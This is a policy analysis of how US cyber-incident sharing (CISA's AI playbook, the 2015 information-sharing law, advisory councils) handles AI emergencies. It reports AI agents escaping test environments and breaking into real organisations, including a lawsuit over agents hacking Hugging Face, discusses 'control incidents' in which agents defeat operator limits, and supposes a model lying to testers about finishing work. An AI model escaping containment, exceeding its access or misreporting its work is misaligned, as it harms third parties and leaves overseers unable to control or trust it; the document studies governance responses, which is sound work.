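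CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the objectives of the exercises, such as finding weaknesses in companies' and agencies' response plans, but not the weaknesses participants found. CISA also wanted to learn about matters "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". Judging by the public descriptions, though, the first exercise started from an attack on an AI system, and nearly everyone CISA quoted about it worked in security. A developer's security staff protect its models from intruders, while another team usually studies what the models can do. The public accounts don't mention anyone from such a team. This may partly explain the playbook's focus, although CISA's mandate is probably the larger reason.

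CISA had promised to publish by the end of 2024. It was two weeks late, and the administration changed six days afterwards.

### What counts as an incident

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that damages, or is about to damage, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on either. The event must also happen "without lawful authority". Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the full definition in *AI Incident Management*. Both work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards.

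An attack on an AI system breaches confidentiality if a thief copies the model's files or reads customers' conversations. It breaches integrity if someone adds false examples to the training data, or hides instructions in a web page so that a model reading the page follows them (prompt injection). It breaches availability if an attacker floods the service with requests until nobody else can use it.

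The general federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, given in a footnote to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is broader than the playbook's because it also counts violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. If a customer breaks a developer's rules by using a model that is working properly to plan an attack, the general definition might cover it, but the playbook's almost certainly does not.

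The playbook also explicitly excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics, according to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). CISA's examples of AI safety are risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It tells companies to deal with safety risks promptly under "their own applicable process or procedures". Excluding safety is reasonable for a cybersecurity agency, which has no special knowledge of, say, biological weapons. But a developer with a safety emergency must then rely on whatever procedures it already has.

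### What companies volunteer

CISA asks companies for two kinds of information. The first is routine information to share before anything has gone wrong: malicious activity they have noticed, trends, their own assessments, and drafts of upcoming reports, like the drafts members gave CISA during Log4j.

The second kind concerns a particular incident or vulnerability. CISA supplies a checklist with nine groups of questions and asks members to email their answers. Members who instead use the encrypted form on CISA's website should let a JCDC representative know by email. Organisations outside the JCDC can write to a shared mailbox. CISA welcomes reports that leave parts of the checklist blank.

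Much of the checklist covers details that a company would also report after an ordinary network break-in: how the attacker got in, which internet addresses they used and when, what they took, who the victims are, and how the company has responded. Many of these details are indicators of compromise, traces that another company can use to check whether the same attacker has entered its network.

Most of the AI-specific questions are about identifying the system. CISA asks for the model's name, version, task, architecture and source, its stage of development, and anything known about its training data. It also asks which outside systems the model could reach directly. An intruder can do far more with a model that can read email or run programs than with one that only answers questions. If the attacker used a request worded to manipulate the model, the company should include the request and the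 model's response. CISA suggests describing the attacker's methods with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so that companies use the same name for the same technique.

Over the longer term, CISA also asks members to build the playbook into their own incident procedures, suggest subjects for technical meetings, help choose the JCDC's priorities, and share what they learn from incidents.

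### What CISA does with a report

CISA first sorts incoming reports by importance. It then checks the information, combines it with other reports, removes identifying details and adds information from its own sources. If the matter needs more work, CISA can open a communication channel for the companies concerned or arrange for their analysts to exchange findings. It may then publish the result, or share it more narrowly with industry, other federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, as far as the sender's Traffic Light Protocol marking allows.

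CISA also lists eight actions it might take with its partners, which it calls enhanced coordination. They include warning victims, sharing tools that detect an attack, and exposing or disrupting the attacker's methods and infrastructure. The partners can take these actions in any combination, often at the same time.

Companies should share information "early and often", but the CISA fact sheet gives no deadline for any of these steps, including a first report, CISA's acknowledgement and a warning to other members. It also assigns the analysis to CISA as a whole, without naming an office or official who must decide what happens next.

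CISA could not have imposed deadlines on companies in a voluntary guide, but it could have set some for itself. For example, it could have promised to answer a serious report within two hours and named the duty officer who would do it.

Sam Kinch, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security and U.S. Cyber Command who now works for the security company Tanium, raised a related problem in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*. Kinch praised the checklist as comprehensive but warned that threat information from companies and local governments had often taken weeks or months to get through the department to partners such as Cyber Command and the FBI. Kinch gave no examples, so it is hard to know how common such delays are. If they still happen, even a report that a company makes within an hour might take weeks to reach the agency best placed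 to act.

### Two cases on the same checklist

The checklist suits some AI emergencies much better than others. Consider two invented cases.

In the first, a hospital group drafts letters to patients with a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is used over the internet. The hospital's software logs in with an access key, a string of characters that works like a password. A contractor accidentally publishes the key in some code. Intruders find it, read letters stored in the hospital's account and use the model, at the hospital's expense, to write fraudulent emails. On Tuesday night the developer notices that the account is sending forty times its usual number of requests and cancels the key.

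In the second case, a developer is testing a new model three weeks before release. Over a weekend, the model reports 4,000 flaws in operating systems, web browsers and network equipment. Engineers check 200 of them and find that 180 are real, and that an attacker could use 60 to take over a machine. The model followed its testers' instructions and stayed inside the test environment, and nobody has attacked anyone.

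| Checklist field | Stolen key | Model that finds flaws in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed incident, seen directly by the developer; no software flaw involved | Not an incident, attempted attack or suspicious activity; thousands of flaws in other companies' products, most of them unconfirmed |
| How first detected | A jump in requests; the leaked key as the way in; internet addresses and times | A planned test; no way in and no traces of an intruder |
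| System and network vulnerabilities | Nothing to patch; a warning that other customers may have published keys too | The 180 confirmed flaws, with no evidence that anyone is exploiting them |
| Affected AI systems | Name and version of the model, the hospital's letter-writing software, the connection between them | Name, version and stage of development, though the model is the cause and nothing has affected it |
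| Affected users or victims | One hospital group, its region, the number of patients, the kind of data lost | None yet; potentially the users of every product on the list |
| Broader impacts | Whether the intruders went on into the hospital's network; effects on the health sector | What each flaw would let an attacker do; otherwise empty |
| Mitigations | Key cancelled and replaced; limits on the account's use | No patches yet; perhaps a delay to the release |
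| Attacker | Unknown, but similar to a group that sells stolen access | Empty |
| Technical data | The intruders' requests and the model's responses | The testers' own instructions and the model's findings; no attacker's files or tools |

The developer in the first case can fill in most of the form by Wednesday morning. CISA can then remove the hospital's name and pass the internet addresses to other developers. If one of them finds the same addresses in its own records, using five more stolen keys, CISA can help warn five more customers who didn't know anything was wrong. No single developer could have seen the whole pattern, and the developers don't have to reveal much about their models to find it.

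In the second case, the field for vulnerabilities is the closest fit. CISA wants to hear about serious flaws that nobody has exploited yet, but it asks companies to send unpublished working attacks through its separate page for reporting vulnerabilities. Since July 2026 the developer could also take the flaws to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, though either report would be about the flaws themselves.

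The more urgent news is that the model can find the next 4,000, and so could anyone who gets to use it. The checklist asks what the model is called and how it works, but not what it can do. Officials who had to decide how worried to be would want to know:

- who can use the model now, and how well the developer guards its files;
- how much money and skill it takes to find each flaw;
- whether the developer's safeguards would stop a customer from repeating the test after release, and how hard anyone has tried to defeat them;
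- whether other developers' models can do the same, or soon will;
- when the developer plans to release the model, and what would persuade it to wait.

The developer could mention a delayed release under mitigations, where CISA's categories include avoiding a risk altogether. But the process does not assign CISA to judge whether a three-week delay is enough, or to ask the makers of browsers and operating systems how long they need. CISA's list of enhanced coordination actions would not help much, because most of them are meant to detect or disrupt an attacker.

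Developers don't have to complete the checklist before reporting, since CISA accepts partial reports. A developer that had just made such a discovery would probably phone someone senior before filling in a form. The exercises may have given it the right number, but the person who answered would still have to improvise everything after the call. The developer's lawyers might also be nervous about putting the details in writing, because the law that protects information sharing covers AI information only when it meets the legal definition of a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

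### Theft, escape and release

The playbook covers attacks on AI systems fairly thoroughly, which makes it useful in one of the worst capability emergencies, the theft of a dangerous model. Copying a model's files without permission is a plain breach of confidentiality, and the checklist would collect the facts needed to trace the thief. But CISA would not learn from the checklist how dangerous the stolen model is. A developer that lost a mediocre chatbot could send in nearly the same report as one that lost the model in the second case.

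The playbook does not cover a developer's decision to publish a dangerous model. The developer has lawful authority to release the files, and releasing them damages no system. Yet people who intend harm may end up with copies of the model, much as they would after a theft.

The playbook's definition is hard to apply when a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network. That company can report the break-in as an ordinary cyberattack. But the developer's own systems may be working normally, and the definition extends to systems that an AI enables or creates, not to those it attacks. If the developer filled in the checklist anyway, it would have to identify its own model as the attacker.

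### Use and revision since January 2025

CISA said it would update the playbook periodically, and Kinch expected regular updates during 2025. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a revised edition, and no company or agency had publicly described using the playbook in a real incident. Companies generally report such incidents privately, so some may have used it without outsiders knowing.

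The best evidence of the playbook's influence is a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told NIST to help bring AI into the standards that incident response teams follow. Raunak and Cihon opened the workshop by proposing two categories of incident. The first was attacks on AI, for which they adopted the playbook's definition word for word. The second covered misuse and malfunction, such as a criminal using a model to help create a bioweapon, or a model failing while it helps to run critical infrastructure. NIST planned to update existing cybersecurity practice for the first category and write new recommendations for the second. The playbook's definition leaves out the second category, and 16 months after the playbook's publication NIST was still sketching how to respond to those incidents.

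Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that during the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped test environments and broke into real organisations. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA responded by recommending ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, models that can act on their own. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", the government's new preferred term for AI.

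NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so defeats its operator's limits. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The agencies also define near-misses, and want companies to agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity, hold drills, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. They also want companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. This guidance covers much of what the playbook leaves out about misbehaving models, but companies don't have to follow it.

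The second invented case still doesn't fit. The model followed its instructions, so there was no control incident. It has harmed nobody, so the case falls outside NIST's proposed category for misuse and malfunction, which requires harm. On a generous reading, the weekend's test could count as a near-miss, because a model so good at finding flaws could foreseeably break out of the next test. But that label would focus attention on containing the model during tests, when the developer's harder problem is what customers could do with it in three weeks.

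## What legal protection do companies have when they share, and where does it end?

A developer whose model had just found 4,000 software flaws would probably consult its lawyers before contacting CISA, and they would start with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies that share technical information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. Lawyers and journalists often call it "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency with the same initials, which did not exist until 2018.

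Sharing under the 2015 law is voluntary. To encourage it, Congress removed some of the legal risks for companies that share, but only when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures. A company that tells officials anything else has to rely on whatever protection other laws offer.

### The two definitions

A cyber threat indicator is the information needed to describe or identify something on a list that Congress wrote, which now stands in section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. In plain terms, the list covers:

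- a security vulnerability, or odd behaviour that suggests there is one;
- a method of exploiting a vulnerability, defeating a security control, or tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- an attacker's scouting of a network, or remote control of machines inside it;
- the harm that an incident has caused or could cause;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

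The last item is broadly worded, but the definition of "cybersecurity threat" limits it. The term means an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. Congress excluded speech that the First Amendment protects and conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service.

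A defensive measure is something a company applies to a system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability, such as a patch or a rule that blocks an attacker's addresses. Congress excluded measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent, so the law does not protect a company that hacks its attacker back.

Both definitions are about harm to computers and data. This made sense in 2015, but it causes most of the difficulty with AI.

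### The protections and their conditions

The U.S. Code gives five main protections to shared indicators and defensive measures. Before sharing them, a company must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

| Subject | What the company gets | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving the information | Reports to the federal government generally have to go through the Department of Homeland Security |
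| Antitrust | Rivals may exchange the information and help each other against a threat | They must do it for cybersecurity, and may not fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or discuss future competitive plans |
| Public records | Federal, state and local officials must withhold the information from people who request it | None beyond sharing under the law |
| Regulators | No government may use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, or to bring an enforcement action over them | Agencies that regulate cybersecurity may use it to inform their rules |
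| Legal privilege | Giving the information to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade secret protection | The company has to label the information as proprietary if it wants officials to treat it that way |

The liability protection covers the act of sharing. Suppose a cloud company tells CISA how intruders reached a bank's files. If the bank sues the cloud company for telling CISA, the court must dismiss the case, but the bank can still sue the company for letting the intruders in.

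Protection also depends on how a company shares. Congress had Homeland Security set up a process for receiving indicators by email or other electronic media, a web form or an automated feed. It made exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared, and for a regulated company that warns its own regulator. A developer that emails CISA and then discusses the problem by phone is therefore fairly well protected. A developer that first phones someone at the White House or the Commerce Department is less protected, at least against lawsuits, although most people would make a phone call in an emergency.

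When a company shares indicators with CISA, Homeland Security has to pass them on to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials there may use them only for purposes that Congress listed. These include cybersecurity, responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, such as computer fraud, espionage and trade secret theft.

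The limit on regulators protects only a company's "lawful activities", and in many enforcement cases the company and the regulator disagree about whether the activity was lawful.

### Four things a developer might share

The 2015 law covers a software flaw found by a developer's model, because it covers vulnerabilities whether a person or a model discovers them. It also covers a proposed patch, which counts as a defensive measure. The developer can tell the software's maker, CISA and rival developers. Even so, the law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised companies to check that the law covers what they plan to do. If they are unsure, or if the law expires, the firm suggested looking for protection in contracts, such as the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle.

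It is arguable that the law covers **an evaluation that shows a dangerous ability** if the ability is hacking, and it almost certainly does not cover other abilities. In the invented weekend test, each of the 180 confirmed flaws that the model found is an indicator, as is a description of how to exploit one. But the more urgent finding, that the model can do this again, identifies no particular flaw and no action that anyone has taken. The developer's lawyers could argue that the ability is an "attribute" of a threat, since releasing the model would probably lead to break-ins. That would stretch the definition, which starts with an action, to cover an ability that nobody has yet misused.

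If the evaluation instead shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the danger is to people, not computer systems, so the evaluation would not count as an indicator. The 2015 law lets officials use indicators to respond to a threat from a weapon of mass destruction, but it does not make all information about such a threat an indicator. If a journalist requested it, the developer would have to rely on the ordinary exemption for trade secrets, and nothing in the law would stop a regulator from using the evaluation.

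Legal protection for sharing a record of a model acting outside its instructions depends on what the model did. If it broke into another company's network, the flaw it used, its methods and the addresses it attacked from could well qualify as indicators. Congress defined a threat by the action, not by who performs it, though it was surely thinking of human attackers. If the model only escaped from its test environment, it still defeated a security control, so the method is probably an indicator too. If it lied to a tester about finishing a task, the law doesn't protect the company for sharing the record.

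Even in the best case for the developer, the law protects only what is "necessary" to describe or identify the threat. A full record of the model's reasoning and actions may run to thousands of pages, most of them irrelevant to the break-in. A lawyer would therefore want to send CISA a short extract, while an investigator trying to learn why the model broke in, and whether it might do so again, would want the full record.

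The law does not cover a proposal that rivals delay a release together. A developer might argue that a joint three-week delay is "assistance" in reducing a threat, because it gives browser and operating system makers time to write patches. But Congress expressly refused to permit boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive planning, and a release date is a very clear example of such planning.

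Ordinary antitrust law would then apply, and courts are wary of agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Good motives may not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and said that the argument belonged in Congress. A short delay tied to specific patches is easier to defend than a ban on competitive bidding, so developers might win such a case, but few general counsels would want to take that risk during an emergency.

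Each developer can lawfully delay its own release for its own reasons. Developers can also exchange technical details of the flaws and then decide separately what to do. Officials can ask each company to wait, but an informal request does not make an agreement between the companies legal. The government can formally sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The process requires findings, consultations and published rules, so officials would have to do most of the work before an emergency began.

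Some specialists are less worried about the definitions. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to update them, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI, and suggests that Congress could add new kinds of attack or write more general language. Both treat AI mainly as a cybersecurity subject, so their updates would help with hacking and theft but would not cover the pathogen case.

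### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year life and has renewed it only for short periods since then.

| Dates | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 30 September to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| 30 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed during a second, partial shutdown |
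| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending act |
| 30 September to 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

*Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), by the law firm DWT, gives the dates of the lapses, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) gives the latest expiry date. On 8 December 2026, three days before that date, House members introduced a bipartisan spending bill. The bill, which had not yet become law, would extend the information-sharing law until 19 March 2027, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

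Almost everyone involved, including the Trump administration, says they want a longer renewal. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if it came with an amendment barring the government from restricting speech, for example by sending the FBI to pressure Twitter or Facebook. He objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how social media companies handled posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election.

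Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has called Paul "the impediment" and accused him of confusing the law with the agency. Peters has a point, because the 2015 law covers technical data and gives nobody power over social media posts. But even without a close connection between the law and the agency, the law is a good place for Paul to attach an amendment, because many companies want it and it keeps expiring.

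Peters sponsored two bills to extend the law to 2035, one without changes and one that would also have renamed it and covered the first lapse. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved its own bill with the same end date, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress again on 2 November. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that they wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Renewal may be politically easier in 2027, because Democrats will control the Senate and Maggie Hassan, who will probably chair the Senate committee, co-sponsored the plain ten-year extension.

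The lapses seem to have done less damage than people predicted. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the law, companies might share less and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". The market did not collapse when the law lapsed for six weeks. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, so companies that kept sharing during the lapses were protected in the end, though they could not have known at the time that they would be.

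There is also fairly little evidence that the law does much good. Wiley Rein credits it with strengthening the response to the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone companies, but the FBI official it quotes in support was praising the companies for inviting FBI technicians into their networks, and did not mention the law. Established partners who trust each other may well share information with or without it. A frontier developer that has never reported anything like a dangerous ability is closer to Daniel's newcomers, and its lawyers are more likely to care whether the law is about to lapse.

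If the law lapses again, information that a company shared beforehand keeps its protection. Companies can also use the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which doesn't expire. It keeps information about the security of critical infrastructure out of public-records releases and, if the company submitted it in good faith, stops others from using it directly in civil lawsuits. The company has to ask for this protection when it submits the information. To protect a model's test results, it would also have to show that they concern critical infrastructure, which is easier for results about a flaw in power-grid software than for results about most other dangers.

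### Meeting officials as a group

Companies sometimes need to advise the government as a group, as well as send it information. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an agency that seeks advice from a group of outsiders generally has to announce the meetings, open them to the public, keep records and balance the membership. Those rules make it unsafe to discuss, for example, which power stations are easiest to attack.

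The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which Homeland Security created in 2006, let companies advise the government without following the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) exempts CIPAC from the act under a power Congress gave the secretary. Companies in each sector, such as energy or water, ran their own council and chose its members. These councils met officials in private and agreed on recommendations, which the government could ignore. Agencies could also set up a temporary group to deal with an urgent threat.

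Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended CIPAC in March 2025. According to Smart Cities Dive, the administration gave only a vague explanation, that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats. The criticism had some merit. A former CISA official who had worked with the councils for more than a decade wrote in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that their membership could be stagnant and their advice uneven. The official also thought that dividing the councils by sector was outdated, because a flaw at one cloud company can affect hospitals, pipelines and banks at once.

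But Noem ended CIPAC without a replacement, and Homeland Security took more than 15 months to produce one. Meanwhile, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group until the department restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. Representatives of several other industries said they had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with officials. This is better evidence than the lapses of the 2015 law that companies hold back information when they lose legal protection.

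The JCDC kept operating throughout. Its members mostly exchange facts, while the advisory committee rules cover group advice. That difference could matter in an AI emergency. If five developers each tell CISA what their own models can do, they are exchanging facts. If CISA asks them to agree on how long everyone should wait before releasing such a model, it is asking for group advice, and the developers may also have an antitrust problem.

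### What replaced CIPAC

On 1 July 2026 Homeland Security set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has four kinds of council:

- sector councils, much like the old ones;
- cross-sector councils, for threats that affect several sectors at once;
- industry councils, for industries that do not fit into one sector;
- regional councils, for risks that companies and local governments in one area share.

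ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption from the open-meeting rules that CIPAC had. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the official notice, in which the department justified the exemption by citing the sensitivity of the subject and the need for a strong partnership with companies. The department set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it for two years at a time.

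The biggest change is that CISA's director now approves the members and can remove them or add others. The government presents the new system as a way to bring in a wider range of organisations, and it argues that state and local authorities are often best placed to manage security. FDD said CISA could now assemble a group quickly when a threat appears, without waiting for an industry to agree on its representatives. This could be an improvement for AI. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms had no natural place in the old system. An industry council could give frontier developers a place, and the former official writing in CyberScoop suggested a cross-sector council on AI threats.

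Companies might reasonably worry that an agency will choose advisers who agree with it. Murray warned that closer federal control could make the councils slower and less independent, and noted that the notice omitted many of the detailed rules in CIPAC's charter, such as those on ethics, meetings and records. FDD wanted CISA to publish its membership criteria and let sectors nominate people.

Companies complain most about liability. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC protected participants from liability, but its successor, ANCHOR-CI, dropped that protection, which companies had valued most. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organisations share warnings, said companies had relied on CIPAC's legal protections to talk candidly. FDD, however,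 wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves those protections.

The disagreement is probably about what to call the old protection. CIPAC's charter relied on a power to exempt advisory committees from open-meeting rules, and a cabinet secretary cannot use that power to give companies immunity from lawsuits or antitrust law. CIPAC did give them privacy. If a hospital group described an embarrassing incident in a closed meeting, a regulator or a patient's lawyer was less likely to hear of it. But people could still request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, as the former official pointed out in CyberScoop. ANCHOR-CI offers much the same privacy, and a company that wants immunity still has to make sure its information qualifies under the 2015 law.

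### Investigations, lawsuits and negligence

In 2026 frontier developers had new reasons to consider who might read their incident reports. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

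On 16 November, California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

If a developer reported such a break-in to CISA within an hour, by the right route and with personal details removed, nobody could successfully sue it for making the report under the 2015 law, and officials would have to keep the report's indicators from the public. But the FTC could still demand the developer's own records of the same events, because Congress did not change companies' duty to cooperate with federal investigations. A state could also still sue over the break-in.

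The developer's lawyers would therefore worry less about the addresses and technical traces than about everything else that people write down in a crisis. An engineer might tell CISA, "We should have cut this test off from the internet." That would help CISA during the response, since it suggests where else to look, but a state's lawyers might later use it to try to prove that the harm was foreseeable. The sentence is probably not an indicator, so the limits on regulators and the protection for privileged information might not apply to it. The safest legal advice is to report later, in less detail and with every sentence checked, whereas CISA asks companies to share "early and often."

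If Congress gave developers immunity for whatever they report, that could shield negligence. A developer that saved money by testing a dangerous model on a badly isolated network could promptly report that the model had broken into another company's systems, and leave that company to pay for the damage. Other developers would then have less reason to isolate their own tests. The threat of legal action can also make people more careful, as the FTC's warning about Log4j apparently did in 2022.

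The 2015 law handles this fairly well for the information it covers, because it protects what a company shares but leaves the company responsible for its conduct. Congress could extend the same terms to reports of dangerous abilities and misbehaving models. Officials would have to keep an emergency report confidential and could not use it against the company that sent it, but regulators and victims could still prove their case from other evidence. Some companies would still hesitate to report because the underlying facts could come out anyway, especially careless developers, whose reports others might need most.

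Congress could also make reporting compulsory. The Congressional Research Service raised this as an option for the 2015 law, and noted that Congress had already moved in that direction in 2022 by requiring some critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. A duty to report would give the careless developer less choice about whether to share information. But the 2022 law provides for occasional, one-way reports about past incidents, and officials facing a dangerous new model would need the developer to keep answering questions for days.

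## Why did partners' trust and the staff behind it weaken?

Companies share information with the JCDC voluntarily, and some members had stopped before 2025, mostly because they thought CISA did too little with what they sent. In 2025 the Trump administration cut CISA's staff, let a support contract lapse and ended CIPAC. Partners who still wanted to share often didn't know whom to call.

### Members who pulled back before 2025

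In February 2024, five outside security professionals who took part in the JCDC said they and many colleagues had stopped contributing or now contributed much less, according to Politico's *Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, an analyst at the security company SentinelOne, said the JCDC "has been dead for a while now".

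An analyst at another company said CISA had once taken months to pass on a tip about an imminent ransomware attack, and that the attackers had hit the victim by then. Politico could not confirm this, because the analyst would not name the victim or give dates. The analyst's company now bypasses CISA when it has information about ransomware.

Members blamed the staffing of the JCDC, which they thought CISA had filled mostly with lawyers and policy specialists. A former CISA official said that only a dozen of the JCDC's roughly 200 staff were technical specialists. When a company posts a fragment of an attack in a Slack channel, someone has to recognise what it is and work out who else needs to know. Policy specialists may be very good at managing relations with companies such as Microsoft, but they usually can't do this analysis.

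Goldstein, who still ran CISA's cybersecurity division, replied that the agency had seen no significant fall in participation and that technical experts from elsewhere in CISA regularly helped. Both accounts could be true. A company that stops posting in the channels is still a member, so membership could keep rising while some of the best analysts stopped taking part. Bryan Ware, a former CISA official who had since taken part from the industry side, was not surprised by the frustration but warned against judging such difficult work too quickly.

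Some evidence from outside the JCDC supports members' complaint that they sent more information than they received. Inspectors general who reviewed sharing under the 2015 law found that agencies were reluctant to share threat indicators widely, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary. Some agencies shared only within the government or with the industry they oversee, and others worried about jeopardising a current operation. Many also had no way to turn classified information into a form they could send to companies. These findings are about the government in general, and the JCDC seems to have done better in at least one crisis, Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

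The JCDC also added members faster than CISA could find work for them, since most joint efforts still involved only a small fraction of the membership. According to OODA Loop, a security news and analysis site, technology officials at the departments of the Treasury and Veterans Affairs called the JCDC promising but still in an "infantile state".

CISA's own advisers heard similar complaints. Ron Green, who chaired the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, said in June 2024 that JCDC members wanted less policy work, better ways to coordinate and a physical place to work together, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. The committee said its recommendations would be successful once the JCDC's purpose was clear to both current and prospective members. This implies that some members were still unsure of that purpose after nearly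 three years.

CISA mostly accepted the criticism. At the June meeting, Easterly said the JCDC needed the government to be responsive and to add value in every interaction, "which has not always been the case". Clayton Romans, the head of the JCDC, said it had been difficult to get resources from the rest of CISA and from other agencies. In October Easterly agreed to all three of the committee's recommendations. But she took four months to reply, and she counted the committee's 60-day deadline for membership criteria from the date of acceptance, which put it in December, about six weeks before the administration changed.

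### Fear of political attack

Some partners also feared that working with CISA might hurt them personally. CISA had forwarded state and local officials' tips about online hoaxes to companies such as Facebook, and many conservatives called this censorship. The JCDC had nothing to do with moderating social media, but its members worried that CISA's critics wouldn't make the distinction.

Partners had seen what happened to the CTI-League, a volunteer group that worked with CISA before the JCDC existed, mostly to protect hospitals from cyberattacks. Its founders received death threats in December 2023, after media reports claimed that they had helped shape a censorship strategy for CISA, which the group denies. League members told Politico that CISA offered them no support. An executive at a cyber intelligence company said the company had cut back a deal to give CISA data about ransomware because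 of this. The company would still give the data to other agencies, and would reconsider if CISA made "a significant showing of support for the community".

Goldstein did not dispute that CISA had failed to contact the League, but said the agency recognised the risks that researchers take. Easterly was also targeted in the same month, when someone made a false emergency call that sent police to her home.

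Hiring more engineers would have helped with slow tips but done little about this fear. The executive's company was still willing to share but preferred a less politically exposed agency.

### How automated sharing faded

Nobody has published figures on how much JCDC members share. The closest measured evidence comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a separate CISA programme that the 2015 law required and that began in 2016. Companies and agencies connect their systems to it and exchange machine-readable threat indicators, without an analyst having to write anything. Participation is free and voluntary.

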